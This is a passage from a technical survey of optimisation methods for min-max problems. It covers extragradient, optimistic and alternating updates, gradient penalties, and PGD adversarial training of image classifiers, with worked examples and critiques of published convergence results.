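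The oldest of these remedies is the extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976. Both sides take a trial step and compute their gradients at the point they reach. They then return to the old point and apply the new gradients from there:

$$\tilde x = x - \eta \nabla_x f(x,y), \qquad \tilde y = y + \eta \nabla_y f(x,y)$$

$$x' = x - \eta \nabla_x f(\tilde x,\tilde y), \qquad y' = y + \eta \nabla_y f(\tilde x,\tilde y)$$

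For $f = xy$ this gives

$$x' = (1-\eta^2)x - \eta y, \qquad y' = (1-\eta^2)y + \eta x$$

and each round multiplies the squared radius by $1 - \eta^2 + \eta^4$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the radius falls from 1 to about 0.61 in 100 rounds. The trial point lies a little further round the circle, so the gradient there is turned slightly inward, and that small inward part outweighs the overshoot of a plain step. On this game the method converges for any step size below 1, and fastest at about 0.71, where each round removes 13% of the radius.

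Each round takes two gradient computations per side instead of one. For losses that are convex for one side and concave for the other, Zhang and colleagues cite a convergence rate of $1/T$ for the parameters averaged over $T$ rounds and $1/\sqrt{T}$ for the latest parameters. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) proves that the method with an extragradient step converges in every "coherent" problem, a class defined by a condition on the solutions that some non-convex losses also meet. In one example outside the convex-concave class, adding the extra step makes a method that spirals outward converge.

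### Optimistic updates

The second gradient is avoidable if the next gradient is predictable. An optimistic update, which goes back to Popov in 1980, keeps the previous gradient in memory and extrapolates from it. With $g_t$ for a side's gradient in round $t$, the defender's rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\big(g_t + (g_t - g_{t-1})\big) = \theta_t - 2\eta g_t + \eta g_{t-1}$$

The attacker uses the same rule with the signs reversed. On the product game with $\eta < 1/2$, the squared radius eventually shrinks in each round by the factor

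$$\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}}{2}$$

For $\eta = 0.1$ this is 0.990, almost the same as for extragradient, at one gradient per side per round.

*Training GANs with Optimism* (Daskalakis, Ilyas and colleagues, 2017) applied the rule to GANs. For losses of the form $x^\top A y$, its theorem guarantees only that the parameters end up near the set of saddle points, at a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\eta}$. *Interaction Matters* (2018) proved exponential convergence to the saddle point itself when $A$ is square and has full rank and the updates use a suitable fixed step size.

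In the simplest experiment in "Training GANs with Optimism", the generator had to learn the mean of a normal distribution, $(3,4)$, against a linear discriminator. Gradient descent circled around this mean, while the optimistic rule converged to it. Adding momentum, a gradient penalty or extra discriminator steps to gradient descent narrowed the cycle but did not remove it. The extra steps narrowed it most.

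They also trained GANs on 40,000 synthetic DNA sequences of six letters, with 50 independent runs for each optimiser and learning rate. When they chose checkpoints by the discriminator's loss on held-out data, the optimistic rule matched the true distribution more closely than the variants of gradient descent. The optimistic rule also worked better with one discriminator step per generator step than with five. This fits the reasoning behind the rule, because the generator's next gradient is harder to predict when the discriminator takes five steps between generator updates. On CIFAR-10, an optimistic version of Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step by its recent gradients, scored higher than ordinary Adam.

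### Negative momentum

Ordinary momentum adds a positive fraction $\beta$ of the last movement to the next one. It speeds up descent along a long valley, but on the product game it pushes the pair further outward. Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018), in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*, therefore tried a negative fraction, which works like friction:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta g_t + \beta(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}), \qquad \beta < 0$$

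Whether negative momentum works depends on the order of updates. "Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics" proves that simultaneous updates on bilinear games still diverge for small negative momentum, and its numerical scan found no momentum value that made them converge. Alternating updates converge with $\beta = -\tfrac12$ for one player and no momentum for the other. The damping is weak, though. On the product game with $\eta = 0.1$, the orbit shrinks by about 11% every 100 rounds.

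| Rule on $xy$, step size 0.1 | Gradients per side per round | Size of the orbit after 100 more rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 1 | 1.64 times |
| Alternating | 1 | unchanged |
| Alternating, momentum $-\tfrac12$ on one side | 1 | 0.89 times |
| Extragradient | 2 | 0.61 times |
| Optimistic | 1 | 0.60 times |

Gidel and colleagues trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, keeping the generator's momentum at 0.5 and varying the discriminator's. Negative values generally gave better images. The researchers attribute this to negative momentum slowing the discriminator's learning, which leaves the generator a more useful gradient. If so, the gain may have come from easing the vanishing-gradient problem rather than from damping the rotation.

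Zhang and colleagues found that momentum helps little in games with curvature. On quadratic games with 100 parameters per side, the best momentum for alternating updates was roughly zero.

### Averaging the weights

Another approach lets the parameters circle and averages them afterwards. This works for alternating updates on the product game. Under simultaneous updates, however, the orbit grows exponentially, and Gidel and colleagues point out that a uniform average can't compensate for that growth. With step size 0.1 and a starting radius of 1, the average is about 0.26 from the saddle point after 100 rounds and about 1.4 after 1,000.

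Practitioners often use an exponential moving average instead, which gives older parameters progressively less weight. The average still circles, but with a smaller radius. If it keeps 99% of its old value in each round, then for the alternating orbit with step size 0.1, its radius is about a tenth of the orbit's.

The guarantees for averages hold only when the loss is convex-concave, and the losses of neural networks are not. For example, in a network that outputs $\theta_1\theta_2 x$, the parameters $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ compute the same function, but their average, $(0,0)$, outputs zero for every input. Daskalakis and colleagues give the lack of convexity as a reason to look for update rules whose latest parameters converge.

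### Different learning rates for the two sides

If the defender uses step size $\eta_1$ and the attacker $\eta_2$, simultaneous updates on the product game multiply the size of the orbit in each round by

$$\sqrt{1+\eta_1\eta_2}$$

The orbit's growth rate depends on the two step sizes only through their product. Making one side's steps ten times larger and the other's ten times smaller stretches the orbit into an ellipse but doesn't change how fast it grows.

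Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, proved that training with two learning rates converges under certain conditions. Their proof applies a 1997 theorem by Borkar, with the discriminator learning fast and the generator slowly. The generator's learning rate must become negligible relative to the discriminator's as training goes on. For each fixed generator, the discriminator must also settle at a stable best response, which may change only gradually with the generator. The product game fails the second condition because, for any fixed $x > 0$, the attacker's parameter $y$ grows for ever. The Dirac-GAN fails it too, and Mescheder and colleagues found that two time scales did not help there.

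A little curvature changes the result. Suppose the loss is

$$f(x,y) = xy - 0.25y^2$$

The attacker's gradient is now $x - 0.5y$, so for a fixed $x$ the attacker settles at $y = 2x$. The eigenvalues change from $\pm i$ to about $-0.25 \pm 0.97i$, and the orbit becomes an inward spiral. The table shows simultaneous updates from $(1,0)$, with the same product of step sizes in every row.

| Defender's step | Attacker's step | Growth per round on $xy$ | Distance from saddle point after 100 rounds on $xy - 0.25y^2$ |
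|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.025 | 1.005 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.005 | 0.14 |
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 1.005 | 0.001 |

A fast attacker stays close to its best response $y = 2x$, so the slow defender is in effect minimising $x^2$, an ordinary function of one variable. The attacker's curvature does little to damp the updates of a fast defender. If the defender's step size exceeds 0.5, simultaneous updates diverge however small the attacker's step size is.

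In GAN experiments by Heusel and colleagues, separate rates produced better images as measured by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which they introduced in the same work. FID compares statistics of real and generated images inside a pretrained classifier, and lower is better. With the DCGAN architecture, separate rates improved the best FID from 21.4 to 12.5 on CelebA, a set of face photographs, but only from 37.7 to 36.9 on CIFAR-10. All the single-rate runs on CelebA eventually diverged. For the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty, separate rates improved the FID on bedroom photographs from 20.5 to 9.5.

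These results support the theory less than they first appear to. In the DCGAN runs the generator had the larger learning rate, up to 50 times the discriminator's. Heusel and colleagues reply that a learning rate doesn't directly measure how much one network disturbs the other. That is reasonable, but it leaves little guidance on which rate to raise. Their toy example, $(1+x^2)(100-y^2)$, does not test the circling, because near the saddle point neither player's gradient depends to first order on the other's variable. The loss curves 100 times more strongly in $x$ than in $y$. With a shared rate of 0.01, each step takes $x$ to about $-x$, which is ordinary overshooting, and a smaller rate for $x$ stops it.

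### Curvature and gradient penalties

GAN researchers can supply the missing curvature through a gradient penalty, a cost on how steeply the discriminator's output changes with its input. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator's slope is its only parameter $d$, so the penalty of Mescheder and colleagues subtracts $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}d^2$ from the loss that the discriminator maximises. It has the same form as the term $-0.25y^2$ above. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium become

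$$-\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\gamma^2 - 1}$$

For small $\gamma$ the pair spirals inward, and at $\gamma = 1$ the rotation disappears. A much larger penalty slows training. At $\gamma = 10$, one eigenvalue is about $-0.025$, so the slowest part of the error takes 20 times as long to decay as at $\gamma = 1$. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (2025) repeats the analysis for a newer GAN loss and also shows that training circles without a penalty and converges locally with one.

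The penalty's target also matters. The Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty uses $(|d|-1)^2$, which pulls the size of the slope $d$ towards 1. The slope at equilibrium is zero, so this penalty pushes the discriminator away from the equilibrium when it gets close. That explains why the cycles persisted when Daskalakis and colleagues added this penalty to gradient descent.

In a GAN, a zero-centred penalty on the discriminator's gradient does not move the equilibrium, because the discriminator is already flat there. Weight decay on an attacker network trained against a classifier penalises the squared size of the attacker's parameters, and it can shift the equilibrium because the best parameters are rarely zero. For example, the loss $x(y-1)$, which the defender minimises over $x$ and the attacker maximises over $y$, has its saddle point at $(0,1)$. Adding $-0.25y^2$ damps the circling but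 moves the resting point to $(0.5, 1)$, so the defender settles at the wrong value.

Two methods from 2026 deal with this bias in different ways. *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (Ruiz, Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) studies updates that pull both sides towards a fixed anchor, often their starting point. A constant pull would also leave a bias. On the product game with step size 0.1, pulling the pair 1% of the way back to its start in each round makes it settle at about a tenth of its starting distance from the saddle point. The pull therefore has to fade relative to the gradient steps. For smooth convex-concave losses, an earlier analysis bounded the squared gradient after $t$ rounds by a rate strictly slower than $1/t$, and the paper improves that rate.

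*Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (2026) adds a moving anchor to the attacker's update through the correction $-s(y-v)$, where $v$ is an auxiliary variable that gradually follows $y$. Both $v$ and the defender move more slowly than the attacker. The correction acts like curvature while the attacker is moving, but it vanishes when $v$ catches up, so it doesn't shift the saddle point. In the continuous-time version of the product game, this is enough for convergence with any positive $s$. The full algorithm also compares loss values before accepting a proposed step.

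### Why updating in turn helps by itself

The curved game also shows why alternating updates do better than simultaneous ones. With equal step sizes $\eta$, one simultaneous round on $xy - 0.25y^2$ multiplies the squared size of the orbit by $1 - 0.5\eta + \eta^2$. The $\eta^2$ term is the outward drift caused by stepping along the tangent. An alternating round lacks this term, so it multiplies the squared size by $1 - 0.5\eta$. At $\eta = 0.6$, simultaneous updates diverge, while alternating updates shrink the orbit by 16% per round.

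The same effect underlies the local result of Zhang and colleagues for losses curved on both sides, in which the number of rounds grows with $\kappa$ for alternating updates and $\kappa^2$ for simultaneous ones. Here $\kappa = L/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature on either side and $L$ bounds all the second derivatives. Alternating updates can use a step size of $1/(2L)$, which multiplies the error by about $1 - 1/(2\kappa)$ each round. Their bound for simultaneous updates uses the much smaller step size $\mu/(2L^2)$, and the factor is $1 - 1/(4\kappa^2)$. For $\kappa = 100$, these bounds guarantee that the error falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every 200 rounds or so with alternating updates and every 40,000 or so with simultaneous ones. Using separate step sizes for the two sides does not improve the worst case.

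They also analysed games in which only the attacker's side is curved, provided that the coupling between the two sides affects every direction of the defender's parameters. Their guarantee for alternating updates then requires fewer rounds, by a factor of about $4L$ divided by the attacker's smallest curvature.

The bounds that Lee and colleagues proved for any starting point separate out the effect of the interaction. Let $\kappa_x$ and $\kappa_y$ be the condition numbers of the two sides, and let $\kappa_{xy}$ be the strength of their interaction relative to their smallest curvatures. Up to constants, the number of rounds for each fixed reduction of the error is

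$$\begin{aligned}
\text{simultaneous:} \quad & \kappa_x + \kappa_y + \kappa_{xy}^2 \\
\text{alternating:} \quad & \kappa_x + \kappa_y + \kappa_{xy}\big(\sqrt{\kappa_x}+\sqrt{\kappa_y}\big) \\
\text{extragradient:} \quad & \kappa_x + \kappa_y + \kappa_{xy}
\end{aligned}$$

If $\kappa_x = \kappa_y = 10$ and $\kappa_{xy} = 100$, these come to 10,020, about 650 and 120. Lee and colleagues also propose Alex-GDA, in which the two sides take turns updating and compute gradients at extrapolated points. It matches the extragradient rate with half as many gradients per round, and it converges on bilinear games, where plain alternating updates circle without converging.

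Without curvature, the best guarantees for alternation concern averages. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* had proved a rate of $1/T$ for finite zero-sum games with an equilibrium in which both players use every choice. Its numerical worst-case search suggested that simultaneous updates are limited to $1/\sqrt{T}$. In September 2026, Nan, Kroer and colleagues (2026), in *AltGDA Achieves Global O(1/T) Ergodic Convergence in Matrix Games*, removed the condition on the equilibrium. For every finite zero-sum game and every starting point, the duality gap of the averages after $T$ rounds is at most

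$$\frac{15}{2\eta T}, \qquad \text{if } \eta \le \frac{\delta}{2\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

Here $L$ bounds the size of the payoff matrix, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, measures how clearly an equilibrium separates the choices it uses from those it does not. With $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after about 21,000 rounds. The proof was checked in the proof assistant Lean. The latest strategies can perform much worse than the averages. Nan and colleagues construct a game with two choices per player in which the gap of the latest strategies stays away from zero whatever the step size.

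Zhang and colleagues also tested alternation on GANs, where none of these conditions hold. On CIFAR-10, alternating updates reached a given image quality in fewer rounds than simultaneous ones, with two optimisers. In a second experiment with a deeper network, optimistic updates improved simultaneous training but did not further improve alternating training. Practitioners mostly alternate already, so an improvement over a simultaneous baseline may disappear in practice.

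### Controlled-Minimax

Luo, Chen and Zhu (2026), in *Controlled-Minimax*, take their remedy from control theory. They differentiate the continuous gradient flow with respect to time, which turns it into an equation for the accelerations of the two sides, and then add feedback terms:

$$u_\theta = -\lambda_\theta\dot\theta + \beta A\dot\phi, \qquad u_\phi = -\beta A^\top\dot\theta - \lambda_\phi\dot\phi$$

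The gains $\lambda_\theta$ and $\lambda_\phi$ act as friction on the velocities, and $\beta$ feeds each side's velocity into the other side's equation through a fixed matrix $A$. Let $C$ bound the size of each block of second derivatives near the equilibrium. If

$$\min(\lambda_\theta,\lambda_\phi) > 2C$$

then the velocity decays exponentially, at a rate of at least $\min(\lambda_\theta,\lambda_\phi) - 2C$. Luo and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium itself is exponentially stable.

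That conclusion does not follow, because the proof covers only the speed, not the distance from the equilibrium. Every acceleration in the system is proportional to the velocities, so once both sides stop, they stay where they are, whether or not they have reached a saddle point.

The product game shows how large the difference can be. In this game $C = 1$, so the condition requires gains above 2. With both gains at 3 and $\beta = 0$, a pair that starts at $(1,0)$ with the velocity of the ordinary gradient flow comes to rest at $(0.9, 0.3)$, still 95% of its starting distance from the saddle point. Higher gains stop it sooner, and with $\beta = 0$ every gain that satisfies the condition leaves it at more than 89% of the starting distance.

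The algorithm that Luo and colleagues print differs from the system in the theorem, because it applies the feedback to gradients instead of velocities. With equal gains $\lambda$, one round on the product game multiplies the squared radius by

$$(1+\eta\beta)^2 + \eta^2(1-\lambda)^2$$

This exceeds 1 for every positive $\beta$, so the pair still moves outward. A gain above 1 also reverses each side's gradient step, so under the theorem's condition the defender would raise the loss on this game and the attacker would lower it.

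The method nevertheless showed clear improvements in experiments. It spiralled into the equilibrium of the Dirac-GAN and covered all eight clusters of a two-dimensional data set on which the baseline collapsed. Luo and colleagues then applied it to StyleGAN2-ada, a large image generator, and trained for seven days.

| Data | FID, baseline | FID, best of nine settings | Range over the last day, baseline | Range over the last day, best setting |
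|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.37 | 2.91 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| LSUN Cat | 10.48 | 8.18 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| FFHQ faces | 7.81 | 5.46 | 0.39 | 0.16 |

Of the 27 combinations of settings and data, 25 beat the baseline, so the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky choice of settings. But the image experiments used gains between 0.001 and 0.1, and even the largest of these satisfies the theorem's condition only if $C$ is below 0.05. Even the Dirac-GAN needs gains above 1. The theorem therefore can't explain these results, and the printed update can't explain the inward spiral on the Dirac-GAN.

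### What carries over to robust classifiers

The neural-network experiments described so far trained generators of images, text or DNA sequences. They show that these update rules can improve samples, but they did not measure robust accuracy. The main reason to try optimistic or alternating updates on a classifier with a trained attacker is that this training shares its min-max mathematics with generator training. That reason is weaker for a per-example attacker, which has no stored parameters that could circle with the classifier's.

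Ordinary positive momentum can work well in adversarial training, even though it makes the product game diverge faster and a rule of thumb from GANs would be to reduce it. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) compared optimisers for adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10. When each pixel could change by at most 8/255 of the full range, gradient descent with momentum gave 45% robust accuracy, against 34% for RMSprop, which rescales each parameter's steps. When the limit was instead on the perturbation's overall Euclidean length, the differences were smaller and plain gradient descent did slightly better than momentum.

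## Solving the attacker's problem before each defender step, 2017 to 2023

The simplest way to avoid circling is to finish the attack before each defender update, so that the defender only has to minimise the worst-case loss. This has been the standard way to train robust classifiers since 2017, although the theory behind it has gaps.

### PGD training

The attack that Mądry and colleagues used starts from a random perturbation in the allowed set and repeats the update

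$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big(\delta + \beta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the attacker's step size and $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ projects the result back into the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$. For the usual pixel budget, projecting means cutting each pixel's change back to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. One round of training looks like this:

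```
δ = random point in the allowed set, for each image in the batch
repeat K times:
    δ = clip(δ + β * sign(gradient of L in x, at x + δ), -ε, ε)
θ = θ - α * (gradient of L in θ, at x + δ, averaged over the batch)
```

On MNIST the budget was 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the attack took 40 steps of 0.01. On CIFAR-10 the budget was 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, and the attack took seven steps of 2. Each attack step needs its own gradient, so a CIFAR-10 round takes about eight times as much computation as a round of ordinary training. Seven steps can still be too few to reach the limit. A pixel whose change starts at $-8$ reaches only $+6$ if every step raises it.

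The inner problem is not concave, so PGD could have stopped at poor local maxima. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD. The loss on adversarial examples also fell steadily during training, with no sign of circling.

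Training against PGD did fail in one case, when the networks were too small. They gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn to classify clean images.

Larger networks gave the best results of 2017. The MNIST classifier labelled 98.8% of clean images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under 20 PGD steps. The same CIFAR-10 network trained only on clean images reached 95.2% on clean images but 3.5% under PGD. Training it against the one-step FGSM attack left it with 0.0% accuracy under PGD.

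Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is now much higher. The top entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, has 73.71% robust accuracy at the same perturbation budget and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. It is a much larger network, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is harder to withstand than 20 PGD steps, so the improvement is probably more than the 28 points between the two figures. Multi-step training also still outperforms methods that use less compute. In the CIFAR-10 comparison in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), only PGD training with averaged weights beat the best one-step method, and it used several times as much compute.

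Researchers still test on MNIST with a budget of 0.3, but often use a stricter measure that requires proof, which PGD can't provide. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified accuracy on it, the share of images for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the label.

### Danskin's theorem

The defender's step in PGD training treats the perturbation as a constant. But the worst perturbation depends on $\theta$, so it isn't obvious that this gives the gradient of the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues justified the step with a theorem that Danskin published in the 1960s. For a single example, write the worst-case loss as

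$$F(\theta) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\delta)$$

and let $\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)$ be the set of perturbations that reach this maximum. If $\mathcal{S}$ is closed and bounded and the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$, then $F$ changes in direction $d$ at the rate

$$F'(\theta; d) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}^*(\theta)} d^\top\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta)$$

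When there is only one worst perturbation $\delta^*$, this simplifies to

$$\nabla F(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^*)$$

The defender can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and differentiate the loss with respect to $\theta$. A small change in $\theta$ also moves the worst perturbation, but this has no first-order effect on the loss, because at a maximum no small allowed change to the perturbation can increase the loss to first order.

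Hamm and Noh (2018), in *K-Beam Minimax*, give a loss that shows how much this can help:

$$L(u,v) = -\tfrac12 u^2 + 2uv - v^2$$

Here the defender controls $u$ and the attacker controls $v$. The attacker's best response is $v=u$, which makes the worst-case loss $\tfrac12u^2$, minimised at $u=0$. The defender's gradient with $v$ held fixed is $-u+2v$. At $v=u$ this equals $u$, the derivative of $\tfrac12u^2$, so the defender moves straight to the minimum.

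If both sides take small gradient steps instead, the pair spirals inward when the attacker's step size is more than half the defender's, and outward when it is less. This loss has no saddle point, since for any fixed $v$ the defender can lower it without limit by making $u$ large, but solving the attacker's problem first still finds the min-max solution.

Adversarial training of neural networks doesn't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. Many networks use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and so have a kink at zero, and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a version of the theorem for losses with kinks, and warns that a point that isn't a true maximiser can give the defender a zero gradient and stop training.

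The loss $\theta\delta^2$, with $\delta$ between $-1$ and 1, shows how this can happen. At $\theta=0.05$ the worst perturbations are $\delta=\pm1$. A gradient attack that starts at $\delta=0$ stays there because the slope is zero. The defender's gradient, $\delta^2$, is then zero too, so neither $\delta$ nor $\theta$ changes. A random start almost always avoids this particular problem.

### An exact attacker and a defender that flips

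Training can also fail to settle when the attacker always finds its best response. Take the loss $\theta\delta$, where $\delta$ is either 1 or $-1$, and start the defender at $\theta=0.05$ with a step size of 0.1. The attacker's best response is $\delta=1$, so the defender moves to $-0.05$. The best response is now $\delta=-1$, so the defender moves back to 0.05. The defender alternates between these two values forever, and the worst-case loss, $|\theta|$, stays at 0.05.

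Danskin's theorem holds in each of these rounds because there is always a single worst $\delta$, so the defender uses the correct gradient. The flipping is the familiar jitter at the kink of $|\theta|$, and it dies out if the step sizes shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit.

This makes the flipping milder than the circling of two players who both take gradient steps, which no schedule of shrinking steps can stop. It may partly explain why the adversarial loss of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network dropped sharply each time they reduced the learning rate, although such drops are also common in ordinary training. Smaller steps do not always stop the oscillation, however, and later work describes exact best responses that cycle between features of the data.

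### When several perturbations are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues concluded from Danskin's theorem that a step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, as long as that gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed with a counterexample that this is false. When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, a step against the gradient at one of them can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

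A small example shows the mistake. Suppose the defender has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and the attacker has two perturbations, with losses

$$L_1 = 2a+b, \qquad L_2 = -2a+b$$

The worst-case loss is $2|a|+b$. At $a=b=0$, both perturbations give a loss of 0. The gradient of $L_1$ is $(2,1)$, and a step of 0.1 against it leads to $a=-0.2$ and $b=-0.1$. That lowers $L_1$ to $-0.5$ but raises $L_2$, and so the worst-case loss, to 0.3. A step of size $\alpha$ raises the worst-case loss by $3\alpha$, so a smaller step still raises it.

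The original proof correctly showed that moving along the gradient $(2,1)$ raises the worst-case loss, but it then assumed that moving the opposite way must lower it. When there is a tie, the loss can rise in both directions. In the example, its rate of change is 5 along $(2,1)$ and 3 along $(-2,-1)$.

*Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* (Cevher, 2023) uses the simpler loss $x\delta$ at $x=0$. That example is less informative because $x=0$ already minimises $|x|$, so no direction leads down. With $L_1$ and $L_2$, lowering $b$ would help, but neither gradient alone points in that direction.

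To find that direction, Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), runs several attacks on the same data and takes a weighted average of their gradients. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that DDi optimises the weights, which are non-negative and sum to one, to approximate the steepest descent direction from a finite set of adversarial examples. In the example, weighting the gradients $(2,1)$ and $(-2,1)$ equally gives $(0,1)$, and a step against this average lowers both losses.

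Exact ties should be rare in a neural network, but near-ties cause the same problem at ordinary step sizes. If $a$ is 0.01 instead of 0, $L_1$ is the only maximum and Danskin's theorem gives a true gradient, but the worst-case loss falls only if the step size is below about 0.013. Near-ties also seem to be common. Cevher's *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* plots the perturbations that an attack finds from different starting points on one image. They are clearly separate but have similar losses. Mądry and colleagues had found the same pattern and taken it as a good sign, because it meant that any PGD run would find a strong attack.

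How much this matters in practice is less clear. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that, on CIFAR-10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. The networks in that comparison had smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales a layer's values using each batch's statistics. PGD training still did better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory can't explain why. Cevher, a co-author, says in his lecture that the lack of descent doesn't seem to matter in practice.

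Plain PGD may work partly because a useful step doesn't have to lower the loss. If the worst-case loss is convex, a small enough step against the gradient at any worst perturbation moves the parameters closer to the minimum, even if it temporarily raises the loss. In that case, training with shrinking steps converges without DDi. A neural network's loss isn't convex, so this explanation is only plausible.

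### Attack networks and jumping best responses

With a trained attacker, solving the attacker's problem in each round would mean training a network to convergence before every defender step. Hamm and Mehra looked for something cheaper. Their defender takes into account how the attacker will respond to its move. If the attacker's parameters are $\phi$ and its next step has size $\beta$, this adds a second term to the defender's gradient, which is the same as adding a penalty to its loss:

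$$L(\theta,\phi) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\big\|\nabla_\phi L(\theta,\phi)\big\|^2, \qquad \gamma = \beta$$

The penalty is large where the attacker could raise the loss quickly, so the defender avoids those points. It is zero wherever the attacker's gradient is zero, so unlike weight decay, it doesn't move a saddle point where both gradients are zero.

On the product game $xy$, the attacker's gradient is $x$ and the penalty is $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}x^2$, so it supplies the defender with the curvature that the game lacks. Hamm and Mehra's printed algorithm updates both sides from the same old state. With a step size of $\eta$ on both sides, each round multiplies the squared size of the orbit by

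$$1-\eta\gamma+\eta^2$$

At the derived weight, $\gamma=\eta$, this is exactly 1, so the penalty cancels the outward drift but the pair keeps circling. The algorithm allows $\gamma$ to be set separately, and a larger value pulls the pair inward. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$, the orbit shrinks by about 5% per round.

Hamm and Mehra trained MNIST classifiers against an attack network, with and without the penalty. They then trained a new attack network against each finished classifier. The table gives percentage error. Pixel values range from $-1$ to 1.

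| Budget | New attack network, plain steps | New attack network, with penalty | FGSM, plain steps | FGSM, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 11.6 |
| 0.4 | 89.7 | 36.4 | 33.4 | 7.9 |

The penalty made a large difference only at the largest budget, where plain training had almost completely failed. On CIFAR-10 the two methods performed similarly. Hamm and Mehra attribute the gain to the penalised defender looking for the min-max solution, whereas they expect plain steps to find a saddle point. But the penalty also adds damping, and it is impossible to tell from the final error rates how much each effect contributed.

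They tried the same idea against one-step gradient attacks, with less effect. At a budget of 0.4, the penalty reduced the worst error over several FGSM attacks from 35.5% to 22.1%, but at 0.3 the worst error was slightly higher with the penalty (14.4%) than without it (13.0%). A new attack network still fooled the penalised classifier on every test image at both budgets.

Anticipating one small step doesn't help if the attacker's best response is far away. Hamm and Noh identify this as the main reason alternating gradient steps fail on their test surfaces. On one surface, the best response jumps from $-0.5$ to $+0.5$ when the defender's parameter changes from negative to positive, and an attacker that moves by small gradient steps can't make that jump.

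The loss $uv+2v^2$, with $u$ and $v$ both between $-0.5$ and 0.5, behaves this way. The worst-case loss is $0.5+0.5|u|$, so the defender should choose $u=0$. If the attacker reaches $v=0.5$ while $u$ is positive, the defender lowers $u$ past zero to $-0.5$. The attacker should now switch to $v=-0.5$, but its gradient, $u+4v$, is still positive, so it stays at 0.5. Training settles at a loss of 0.25, with no oscillation to signal a problem. This loss looks better than the true optimum of 0.5, but the actual worst-case loss is 0.75.

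Hamm and Noh's K-beam method keeps $K$ candidate attackers instead of one. In each round, every candidate takes a gradient step, and the defender responds to the one with the highest loss. If several candidates have losses within a small tolerance of the highest, the defender uses a weighted average of their gradients, similar to DDi but with random instead of optimised weights. In the example above, two candidates at $v=0.5$ and $v=-0.5$ are enough to make the defender oscillate around zero and converge if its steps shrink.

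Their theorem guarantees that the lowest worst-case loss reached so far converges to the true minimum, provided that the loss is convex in the defender's parameters and the candidates stay close to all of the attacker's best responses. $K$ must therefore be at least as large as the number of local maxima. This is easy for a few test surfaces but looks infeasible for an image classifier, given how many separate maxima Mądry and colleagues found around single images. Hamm and Noh report clear gains in stability and speed on their surfaces, on GANs and on domain adaptation, which trains a classifier to work on a new kind of data, but they did not measure robust accuracy in those experiments.

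### Measuring whether an attack has converged

The loss alone doesn't tell a practitioner whether an attack has finished, because the highest possible loss differs from image to image. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a measure that has the same target for every image, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

$$c(\delta) = \max_{\delta'\in\mathcal{S}}\;(\delta'-\delta)^\top\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

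This is how much further the attacker could raise the loss if the loss were a straight line from here on. For the usual pixel budget it has a closed form:

$$c(\delta) = \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_1 - \delta^\top\nabla_x L$$

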